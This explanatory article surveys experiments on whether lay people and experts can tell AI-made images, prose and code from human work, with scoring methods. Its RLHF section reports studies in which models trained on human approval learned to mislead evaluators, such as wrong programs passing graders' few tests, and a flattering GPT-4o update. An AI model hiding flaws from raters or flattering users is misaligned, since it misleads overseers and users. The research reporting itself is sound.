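# AI output that passes for human work and AI output that meets expert standards: the evidence and how to measure the difference

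## Three questions about an AI-made work, and how the answers are scored

Researchers have run many experiments in which people judge pictures, prose and computer code made by generative AI. Ordinary viewers and readers often take AI output for human work, and sometimes like it better, while specialists reject the same output. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because the judges were answering different questions. Some had to say whether a person or a machine made the work, and others had to say which of two works they preferred. A professional reviewer usually decides whether the work is good enough to publish, buy or put to use.

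The same AI-written passages can do well on one test and badly on another. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and paid writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to do the same. When the models were given a prompt with instructions and sample passages, Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 97% of their output. College-educated general readers, who weren't told which passages were AI-written, still tended to pick the AI passage in a pair as the better written. Readers with MFA training preferred the human one by a wide margin. The researchers then fine-tuned one model by training it further on each author's complete works. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages,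 and both groups of readers tended to prefer them to the human ones.

Even the MFA-trained readers did not quite answer the professional's question, which is whether a work meets a fixed standard. They had to choose one passage from each pair, which they could do while thinking that neither deserved publication, or that both did.

### How the three answers come apart

Philosophers and computer scientists drew similar distinctions before the current systems existed. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) quotes two criteria that Margaret Boden proposed for a program that makes art: people cannot distinguish its work from a human's, "and/or" they see as much aesthetic value in it. The "and/or" means that a program could meet one criterion without meeting the other. Mark Riedl's version of the Lovelace test comes closer to applying a standard. A judge names a type of work and sets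 criteria for it in words, and the program passes if the judge is satisfied that the result meets them. Riedl also wants a referee to confirm that the task is realistic for an average human, so his standard is well below a professional one.

There are real examples of many of the combinations. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators identified the right author of exam questions 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and rated ChatGPT's questions slightly higher for cognitive level and relevance to clinical scenarios. Those questions were both undetected and acceptable, though people had refined and screened them first. In an experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), poetry readers identified AI poems with 46.6% accuracy and rated them higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty. The experiment tested detection and liking, but not whether a poetry editor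 would publish the poems.

People can also accept work that they recognize as AI-made. A software maintainer may see at a glance that an AI wrote a patch and merge it because it fixes the bug. Another patch may read exactly like a colleague's work but break the program.

### Turing's criterion

The idea that a machine succeeds when people fail to detect it goes back to Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his "imitation game", an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The original criterion therefore compares the interrogator's error rate when a machine is pretending with the error rate when a human is pretending.

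Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this figure is a forecast, not Turing's criterion for passing, though people often treat it as the pass mark, as Gajewska does. The forecast is also modest, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time is fooled in only three games out of ten.

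Language models have since gone well past it under some conditions. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-player experiment with nearly 500 participants, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a model at once. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a character to play, and in 36% when it did not. The interrogators had five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and used the older GPT-4, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. The experiments differ in more than their time limits, so time alone may not explain the gap, but passing clearly depends on the model, its instructions and the conditions of the game.

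Turing's game does not test whether an answer is right or a piece of work is good. In his sample answers, the witness declines to write a sonnet, saying "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for half a minute and gives 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing wrote that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would expose it. The interrogator also cannot demand practical demonstrations. Under these rules, a system capable of expert work may do better by hiding that ability. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the San Diego experiment, said that the models won by making mistakes like a human would.

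Turing imagined a tougher interrogation, in which the questioner presses a witness on why a sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". A literary scholar could learn a lot about the witness from the answers, but the verdict would still be "human" or "machine".

### Two kinds of expertise

If the average interrogator is too easy to fool, the obvious remedy is to use experts, but researchers use that word for two sorts of people. A domain expert has training or a job in the field of the work, such as a professional artist, a fiction writer with a graduate degree, or a software maintainer. An experienced AI user often works with AI output and so knows its common patterns. Someone can be both or neither, and a person without training in the field is a lay judge of the work, however much AI output they have seen.

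The experiment that best shows the difference uses "expert" in the second sense. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to label 60 articles as human or AI-written, half of them by GPT-4o. Five annotators who often used AI for writing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Four others caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing. The paper calls these four "nonexperts", but three worked with words: a writer, a transcriber who also edited, and an English tutor who was also a copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and used AI every day, but not for writing. The five "experts" were mostly editors, proofreaders and content writers, so most had professional experience with text as well as frequent practice using AI for writing.

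This suggests that neither skill with prose nor daily use of AI is enough alone. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine people, and Russell and colleagues chose four of the five experts by their scores. Only four of their ten recruits passed the screening, although all ten used AI often and had a professional background in writing or editing, so even having both guarantees little.

Domain experts with no known skill at spotting AI output tend to do badly at it. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) compared the original abstracts of 15 published urology studies with three AI-written abstracts per study, based on the same material. Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Their credibility ratings did not differ by author.

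*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies and found accuracy mostly near chance, although many of the judges were specialists. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons, for instance, identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time. Among the exceptions were two people who rate applicants to a physical-therapy programme, who reached 97% and 99% accuracy on AI-written personal statements.

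A short lesson can give people some familiarity with AI output. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 analysts employed by the US government half an hour of instruction on the usual flaws of AI images, and their accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. A picture editor's judgement takes much longer to acquire, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of expertise separately.

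Some studies use the term "domain expertise" even more loosely. Gajewska applies it to master's students of cognitive and computer science in a task about paintings. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), an experiment on news texts, uses it for participants' self-reported familiarity with fake news.

### Scores for telling AI from human work

In a discrimination test, judges label each work as human or AI, as blog readers did in one popular quiz on AI art. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. Accuracy is misleading when the test includes more works of one kind than the other. In the urology experiment, 45 of the 60 abstracts came from AI, so a judge who labeled every abstract "AI" would have scored 75%. The urologists were right in about 53% of the labels they committed to.

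Two rates repair this. The hit rate is the share of AI works that the judge correctly calls AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of human works that the judge wrongly calls AI. Neither means much without the other, since a suspicious judge will have plenty of hits and plenty of false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

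The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. The formula comes from signal detection theory. In this model, every work gives the judge some impression of "AI-ness", and the impressions from human works and from AI works form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′. The judge says "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. A more suspicious judge has a lower threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell AI works from human ones.

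Suppose two judges each see 100 AI pictures and 100 human ones. Both identify 80 of the AI pictures, but the first also mislabels 20 human pictures as AI, and the second mislabels 70. Since z(0.80) is 0.84, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.70) is 0.52, the first judge has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and the second has 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. Judged by hit rate alone, they would look equally good. Applying the same calculation to the published average rates puts the urologists and the article readers on one scale.

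| Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invented judge | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Second invented judge | 80% | 70% | 0.32 |
| Urologists, all AI abstracts | 49.3% | 37.6% | 0.30 |
| Urologists, abstracts by Claude only | 40.0% | 37.6% | 0.06 |
| Article readers who did not use AI for writing | 56.7% | about 52% | about 0.1 |
| Article readers who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

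The urologists' hit rate of just under 50% looks like pure guessing, but they did separate the works a little, because they called human abstracts AI less often still. With the abstracts by Claude, Anthropic's model, even that small edge almost vanished. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count and one to each total.)

Judging whether training has worked also requires counting false alarms. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which lessons raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5, so some of the gain may have come from people becoming more suspicious of every face. In their own study, analysts improved mainly on real photographs, by 14.2 points.

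### Scores for preference, agreement and acceptance

In a blind comparison, the judge chooses between two works without knowing who made them. The win rate is the share of choices that go to the AI work. Many papers instead report an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a win rate of 75% means odds of 3. Readers need to know which two odds a ratio compares. Hack and colleagues, for example, divide the odds of a correct label on an AI abstract by the odds of a correct label on a human one, and get 0.56.

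Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human passage. In a forced choice each of these is the other turned upside down, so with a win rate of p the ratio comes out as a square:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

These odds ratios make preferences look larger than they are. For MFA-trained readers judging the fine-tuned model's fidelity to an author's style, the paper gives an odds ratio of 8.16 and a win probability of 0.74, which means they chose the AI passage a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times. When the same readers judged the writing quality of models that were only prompted, the odds ratio of 0.13 corresponded to an AI win rate of about 27%. The general readers' odds ratio of 1.82 corresponds to a win rate of about 57%.

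Kappa (κ) measures how far judges agree with one another beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 70% of works and chance alone would give 50%, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Full agreement gives 1. Fleiss' κ extends the measure to larger panels. The eight urologists had a κ of −0.009 on the abstracts' authorship, so they agreed about as often as expected by chance. High agreement does not make judges right, since a whole panel can share a mistake.

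Kappa is most useful beside a win rate, because similar win rates can come from very different levels of agreement. General readers chose the prompted models' passages 57% of the time, with a κ of 0.08, which suggests that individual tastes varied widely and leaned slightly towards AI. MFA-trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passages for quality 58% of the time, but with a κ of 0.67. They largely agreed on which passage in a pair was better, and they chose the AI's somewhat more often than the human's.

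Researchers usually score professional acceptance as the share of works that reviewers would pass, or as points on a rubric (a written list of criteria). Because reviewers also turn down plenty of human work, either score needs a human baseline, which is the score that accepted human work gets from the same judges under the same conditions. A claim that AI work matches this baseline needs a test of equivalence, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

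## Why work can pass with most people and fail with experts

Lay judges and experts can disagree about an AI-made work for at least four reasons. Experts may check more things. Models may have been trained on the approval of raters who could not see certain flaws. Lay judges may mistake ease of reading for quality. And the people who publish AI work have usually discarded the obvious failures first. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions about what would make the two groups agree.

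### How many requirements a judge checks

Professional work often has to meet many requirements together, and one failure can sink it. A patch may pass every automated test and still be one that a maintainer won't merge. The simplest model of this assumes that a work meets each requirement with the same probability p, independently of the rest. A judge who checks k requirements, and rejects the work on finding any failure, then passes it with this probability:

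P(pass) = pᵏ

If a work has 20 requirements and independently meets each with probability p = 0.95, a judge who checks three of them will pass it 86% of the time, and a judge who checks all 20 will pass it 36% of the time. About half of such works would therefore pass the first judge and fail the second, even though both judges correctly assess every requirement they check.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Passes 3 checks | Passes 20 checks | Gap |
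|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 1% | 50 points |
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 61 points |
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 50 points |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 15 points |

The gap is widest when p is about 0.89, so improving a weak model can make lay judges and experts disagree more. Their disagreement shrinks again only when failures are very rare.

Independence is a strong assumption, because failures can cluster in two ways. First, some works may be good throughout and others poor throughout. If half the works meet every requirement and the other half meet each with probability 0.9, the average is still 0.95 and lay judges still pass 86% of works, but experts pass 56% instead of 36%. Second, failures may be concentrated in particular requirements. If every work meets the three requirements that lay judges check, and all the failures (still one per work on average) are among the other 17, lay judges pass every work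 and experts still pass only 36%.

Scores on benchmarks of office work can be low when an answer must meet every requirement. For *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), professionals wrote questions about realistic spreadsheets. Each question had 3 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, with an average of about 11. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of its attempts. A model that met each of 11 independent criteria about 92% of the time would score roughly the same. One failed answer, by the model Muse Spark 1.3, left out three tenancies that qualified only because of a break clause recorded on another tab. A reader who never opened the file would have no reason to suspect the omission.

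*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) contains 223 tasks, each of which depends on noticing something that an experienced practitioner would notice. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company, with a 48-hour deadline and 60 days of exclusivity. Models calculate what the company is worth but overlook that these terms suggest the buyer thinks the price is low. Answers that failed a mandatory criterion of this kind still met roughly half of the other criteria, so they could look thorough to anyone who didn't know what was missing. Answers that passed scored about 83% for quality. The two figures may not be on quite the same scale, but they suggest that answers that meet the mandatory criterion tend to be better in other respects too, as in the first kind of clustering.

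Experts could also differ from lay judges by being stricter about the same things. *EverydayBench* (2026), which scores AI agents on everyday digital work, lets strong marks on one component make up for weak marks on another. The pass rate for the same set of runs falls from 54% with a cutoff of 75% to 32% at 85% and 7% at 95%. A low expert pass rate therefore doesn't prove that experts check for additional things.

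In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying the checks themselves by randomizing how long website visitors could look at each picture. Visitors correctly identified AI images 72% of the time after one second, 77% after five and 82% after 20. Unlimited time brought no further gain, perhaps because viewers had run out of things they knew how to check. Asked why they thought an image was AI-made, 61% of commenters mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings. But when the researchers annotated the harder images themselves, they found faulty objects slightly more often than faulty anatomy.

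An artist can see faults in a picture that people miss if they never ask what its details are meant to be. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, a blog post about a quiz on AI art, a digital artist called Ilzo criticizes an AI picture of a ruined gateway that the quiz's organizer especially liked. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she says. She points out that the gateway's ornaments don't look like anything, even a worn-down version of anything, and that one column has a sort of door where the matching column has arches that trail off.

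### Training on approval

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *The Polite Liar* (2025) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This last stage rewards answers that raters are predicted to prefer, whether or not the raters' judgments were correct.

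A little arithmetic shows why this can reward concealment. Let f be the share of answers that contain a flaw and d the chance that a rater notices it. If raters approve every answer in which they see nothing wrong, then:

approval rate = 1 − f × d

If 40% of answers contain a flaw and raters notice half of those flaws, they approve 80% of answers. Halving the number of flawed answers raises approval to 90%, but so does leaving the flaws in place and making raters half as likely to notice them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training may produce either one, depending on which is easier to learn. If raters never notice a certain flaw, removing it doesn't increase the reward.

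Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that were weak even by the standards of the time. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. The researchers trained both with RLHF, then asked people to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts.

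| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. With general preference ratings it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

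The programming result links approval to the number of checks people make. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. A correct program had to pass every test for its problem, about 34 on average. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote and fail on requirements the student hadn't tested, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't missing errors through lack of effort. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, people mistook wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

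A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, undercuts the story results. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never received the stories. Under those conditions the model could learn to sound right with little chance of learning to give correct answers. They then repeated the training with general preference ratings, full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not decline as it had before.

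*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements. It also reports that problem descriptions were cut off in about a third of the programming tasks, but says it would be somewhat surprising if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply printed in the same piece, Wen's team said that training systems commonly shorten texts, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it.

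The story figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the grader has the facts. The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues accept the general argument and say that optimizing for users' approval has misled people in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a related public case of training gone wrong, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering.

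In prose, the hidden flaw is more likely to be conventionality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers that an untuned model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these raters' choices perfectly would have the same bias, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it. *What genre of writing is AI-generated poetry?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the raters are not usually chosen for expertise, and that poets often break the expected pattern on purpose.

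### Ease of reading

Readers often judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it feels to understand, which psychologists call "processing fluency". *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that polish used to be a reasonable sign of care, because articulate prose took education and editing. Language models make polished prose almost effortless to produce, whether or not the content is right. In the paper's experiment, readers gave fluent false text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

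Lay readers may also judge literary quality by how easy a text is to read. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often defended their choices by saying that a passage "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and they praised clarity and conciseness. These are virtues, and in a manual they may be the main ones. In fiction or poetry, though, a writer may leave an image unexplained or break a sentence for effect, and a reader who expects easy prose can mistake the difficulty for incoherence. That could partly explain why poetry readers rated AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. These findings don't settle whether the experts' taste is more than convention.

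Being easy to read can also help AI text pass as human. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. People who were told after each pair whether they had been right relied less on this assumption.

The explanation doesn't fit code well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RLHF made incorrect programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, and the students accepted more of them. When the students couldn't follow a program, they had to rely on their few tests.

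### Selection before anyone judges

People rarely publish a model's first output. They generate several versions, discard those with visible faults and show the best. If they can see only some of the faults, this selection widens the gap between lay and expert verdicts. In the 20-requirement example, suppose a publisher discards every draft that fails any of the three lay checks. Lay judges then pass every published work, while experts pass 42%, up from 36% without selection, so the gap grows from 50 to 58 points. A publisher who could check all 20 requirements would satisfy both groups, but would need an average of 2.8 drafts for each published work, compared with 1.2 for the publisher who checks only three.

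Kamali and Nakamura's team measured how much hand-picking AI images makes them harder to identify as AI-made. For their main experiment, they had made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that didn't look AI-made at first glance. They later took 39 of these, generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt, and showed viewers all 482 new images. The hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. Viewers identified one hand-picked image 37% of the time and 12 new versions of it 42% to 83% of the time. But for 21 of the 39 prompts, at least one new image was at least as hard to identify as the hand-picked one, so much of the advantage seems to come from having many images to choose from.

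The organizer of the AI art quiz was open about choosing both the AI and human pictures selectively. He rejected AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided most pictures in the familiar "house style" of the image generator DALL-E. He chose prestigious human works with lasting reputations, and avoided subjects that would reveal a human artist. He acknowledges that the AI pictures in the quiz don't represent the ones people see every day. Selection can't fully explain the gap, because benchmarks such as *GDP.xlsx* score a model's completed attempts without picking the best, and most still fail.

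### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test whether lay judges accept more work because they check fewer things by giving them the experts' checklist and enough time to use it. If the lay judges then reject the works that experts reject, they had missed the faults because they weren't looking for them. If they find the same faults and still prefer the AI work, the two groups want different things, and more checking won't make them agree. Some checks will need training as well as a list, as Ilzo's did.

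Judges who share a standard can still disagree if each checks only part of the work. Two people who each check three of the 20 requirements at random would agree on their verdicts with a κ of only about 0.14, while two who check everything would agree completely. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers agreed about as little as that on the prompted models' passages, while MFA-trained readers reached κ values of 0.41 to 0.58. Partial checking could explain the general readers' low agreement, but so could varied taste, and the comparison is loose because both groups were choosing between passages, not passing or failing them. A strong, shared preference for easy prose would have made the general readers agree more, so their low agreement counts against ease of reading as the main cause in that experiment.

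An editor could test the effect of reading ease by making AI passages harder to read, without changing what happens in them, and making human passages easier. Lay readers' preferences should then shift towards the human work, and experts' preferences should shift much less.

Testing the approval argument requires comparing how often judges accept flawed outputs from the same model before and after training on ratings. If they accept a larger share after training, the flaws have become harder to see. A better test would train one copy of the model on lay ratings and another on expert ratings. Chakrabarty's results hint at the outcome, because MFA-trained readers came to like AI prose after the model was fine-tuned on authors' books. But that fine-tuning changed many things about the writing at once.

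Of the four explanations, selection takes the least work to test. Researchers can draw outputs at random from the same prompts that produced the published ones and show both sets to lay people and experts. If people without training selected the published outputs, lay approval should be much lower for the random set, and expert approval only a little lower.

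## Telling AI images from human art

Two large tests from 2024 measured how well artists and other people can spot AI-made pictures. The first used AI images much as the generators had produced them, and professional artists did far better than the public. For the second, a blogger chose the most convincing images he could get, and the artists' lead shrank to a few points. Later tests have mostly found that artists have a small lead or none, but no later test has shown professional artists pictures from the latest generators.

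### Images as the generators made them

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) used 280 human works supplied by the 53 artists who made them, 40 in each of seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil or acrylic painting, photography, sketch and watercolour. To get AI images of similar subjects, the researchers ran ten works from each style through a captioning program and gave the captions to five image generators: DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and versions of SDXL that CivitAI users had tuned to particular styles. This produced 350 AI images, apparently without selecting the best. The researchers also cropped signatures out of the human works and made every image square.

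Three groups took the test. The first was 177 crowdworkers, none of them full-time artists. The second was 3,803 professional artists who answered a call on social media, and the third was 13 professional artists whom the researchers knew to have experience in identifying AI images. Each person saw 20 randomly chosen images, one at a time, and rated each on a five-point scale from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)". The researchers threw out answers about images that the person had seen before, and every "not sure". The published error rates give these results, with d′ worked out from them:

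| Judges | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 59% | 41% | 0.47 |
| Professional artists | 75% | 75% | 24% | 1.38 |
| Professional artists experienced with AI images | 83% | 85% | 21% | 1.87 |

The gap between the first two groups is large, but it may overstate how well artists in general can spot AI images. People who volunteer for a test like this probably care about AI art and may have had practice at spotting it. Dropping the "not sure" answers also raises scores most for judges who know when they are guessing.

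The 13 experienced artists had both kinds of expertise, in art and in AI output. They caught 11 percentage points more of the AI images than the other professionals did, but mistook human art for AI only 3 points less often. Their 83% accuracy corresponds to 166 correct answers out of 200, so its margin of error is at least five points either way.

The artists' lead also depended on the style. Professionals beat crowdworkers by 19 points on cartoons (82% against 64%) but by only 9 on oil and acrylic paintings (66% against 57%). Professionals also caught more of the SDXL images (84%) than of the Midjourney images (62%). The experienced artists caught 20 of the 23 Midjourney images they judged but only 15 of 23 from Firefly, then the newest of the major generators. Ha and colleagues suspect that these artists had learned to recognize images from the popular generators but not yet those from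 Firefly. That is plausible, but with only 23 images from each generator, the difference could be due to chance.

### Hand-picked images

The second test is an AI art quiz that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in the autumn of 2024 and described in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*. More than 11,000 of his readers judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The pictures fell into four categories: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. The median score was 60%. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also disliked AI art averaged 68%.

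Alexander published the full set of answers, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed them in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Of the 50 pictures, 26 were AI-made. Respondents correctly identified AI pictures 58% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook human pictures for AI 37% of the time (the false-alarm rate). This gives a d′ of about 0.5, almost the same as the crowdworkers' in the earlier test. An artist who scored 66% without favouring either answer would have a d′ of about 0.8, well below the professionals' 1.38 in the earlier test.

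The main reason for the smaller lead is probably that Alexander's selection had removed much of what artists go by, such as deformities, familiar AI styles and human subjects that the generators of the time couldn't manage. Lay judges scored about 60% in both tests, which would make sense if most of them had never used those cues. (Blog readers with an interest in AI may also just be better at this than crowdworkers.)

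The mix of pictures probably also reduced the lead. Three of the four categories were mainly painting, and in the earlier test professionals had their smallest lead on oil and acrylic. Alexander's group of artists may also have included some who didn't make a living from art, because the top answer on his form covered people for whom it was "my job or my greatest passion".

Participants reported their familiarity with human art and with AI art separately, and greater familiarity with either went with higher scores. Chen and colleagues report 59% for people who knew basically nothing about human art and 67% for self-described experts. For AI art, scores rose from 58% among people with no familiarity to 65% among those who regularly made or critiqued it. These groups overlap, so the two gains can't be added together.

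Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Alexander said he didn't know how to separate luck from skill here, but a rough calculation helps. If every picture were equally hard, someone who was right 66% of the time would score 49 or more about once in 40 million attempts, compared with about once in 30 for someone who was right 90% of the time. Those five were therefore far better than the average artist, unless they had help. The quiz was open to anyone online, and nobody could check whether people had taken it twice or read discussions of it first.

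Respondents also named a favourite picture. They preferred AI pictures only slightly, as these made up 52% of the set and got about 56% of the votes, though the two most popular pictures and six of the top ten were AI-made. Chen and colleagues found that 77% of respondents thought a human had made their favourite, while only 55% of other people thought so of the same pictures. The effect was just as strong for AI-made favourites and among self-described art experts. Because people chose a favourite after judging all the pictures, the data can't show whether liking a picture made people think it was human-made or thinking so made them like it.

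However, AI pictures that people like can still be identifiable as AI. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) used an older generator, DALL·E 2, to make 50 pictures in the styles of well-known painters, and paired each with a lesser-known work by a famous artist. One group of students chose the picture they preferred in each pair, and another chose the one they thought a computer had made. The first group preferred the AI pictures slightly more often than not, and the second identified them slightly more often than chance. The AI pictures that the first group liked best were also easier for the second group to identify, so some of the features that marked them as AI may have made them attractive.

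### What artists look for, and how it misleads them

Ha's team asked the 13 experienced artists to examine the six AI images that had fooled the other professionals most often. Several of the faults they pointed out involved the artist's materials. Artists usually sketch in one medium, but one of the AI sketches had pencil marks, charcoal marks, and some lines that looked like neither. In an otherwise rough oil painting, the moon was perfectly round and clean, as if drawn on a computer.

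Other faults conflicted with how paint physically behaves. Watercolour is transparent, so a painter normally works from light to dark and leaves the paper bare for white areas. One AI watercolour had white quills over a dark area, and another had a white highlight over a dark area. But some watercolourists add highlights in opaque white. The artists knew that all six images were AI-made when they criticized them, so their comments don't show how often the same faults appear in human work.

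A third kind of fault is detail without a purpose. In one of the six images, the reflections in a figure's eyes didn't match, and the ends of the hair ran against the rest. The digital artist Ilzo gave the fullest example when she criticised *Ancient Gate*, the AI picture of a ruined gateway in Alexander's quiz. Besides the mismatched columns, she noticed disks that seemed meant to match but differed in size and colour, and a border that protruded along only most of its length. The patches of red and blue paint were supposed to suggest wear, but she couldn't work out what the gate would have looked like when new. She said that when human artists don't know what a detail should be, they paint it vaguely so that nobody is drawn to inspect it.

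Chen and colleagues report that about nine in ten respondents recognized *Ancient Gate* as AI-made, so Ilzo was not unusual in spotting it. She and Alexander disagreed about whether the picture was any good. Her eye for detail helped her identify AI pictures, but in this case it mattered more for judging quality.

Artists also seem to rely on different cues than software does. Hive, a commercial detector, beat every human group in Ha's test, with 98% accuracy and no false alarms. The researchers then treated some images with Glaze, a tool that subtly alters a picture to stop AI models from copying the artist's style. Hive caught 79% of the treated AI images, while the experienced artists caught 91%.

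The artists' most frustrating errors came from taking human mistakes for AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the latch in the window's shadow was in a slightly different place from the latch on the window. The experienced artists took this as a sign of AI, but a human painter had been careless. Looking harder for faults won't prevent these errors, because a fault is good evidence of AI only if people rarely make it, and inexperienced artists make plenty of faults.

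People can mistake paintings by masters for AI images. Some of Alexander's readers insisted that a painting of the dead Christ had to be AI because its anatomy was so bad, but Giovanni Girolamo Savoldo painted it in the sixteenth century. Sixty percent of respondents called Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* AI-made, perhaps because its Greek lettering looks like gibberish to people who read only English. Style also misled respondents, who took all the AI-made Impressionist pictures in the quiz for human work and the only human one, a Gauguin, for AI.

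False alarms matter most where AI pictures are rare. Suppose an art competition receives 1,000 entries, 100 of them AI-made, and its judges have the same hit and false-alarm rates as Ha's experienced artists. They would flag about 85 of the AI entries and 187 of the human ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged entries would be human work.

### Whether the artists' lead has lasted

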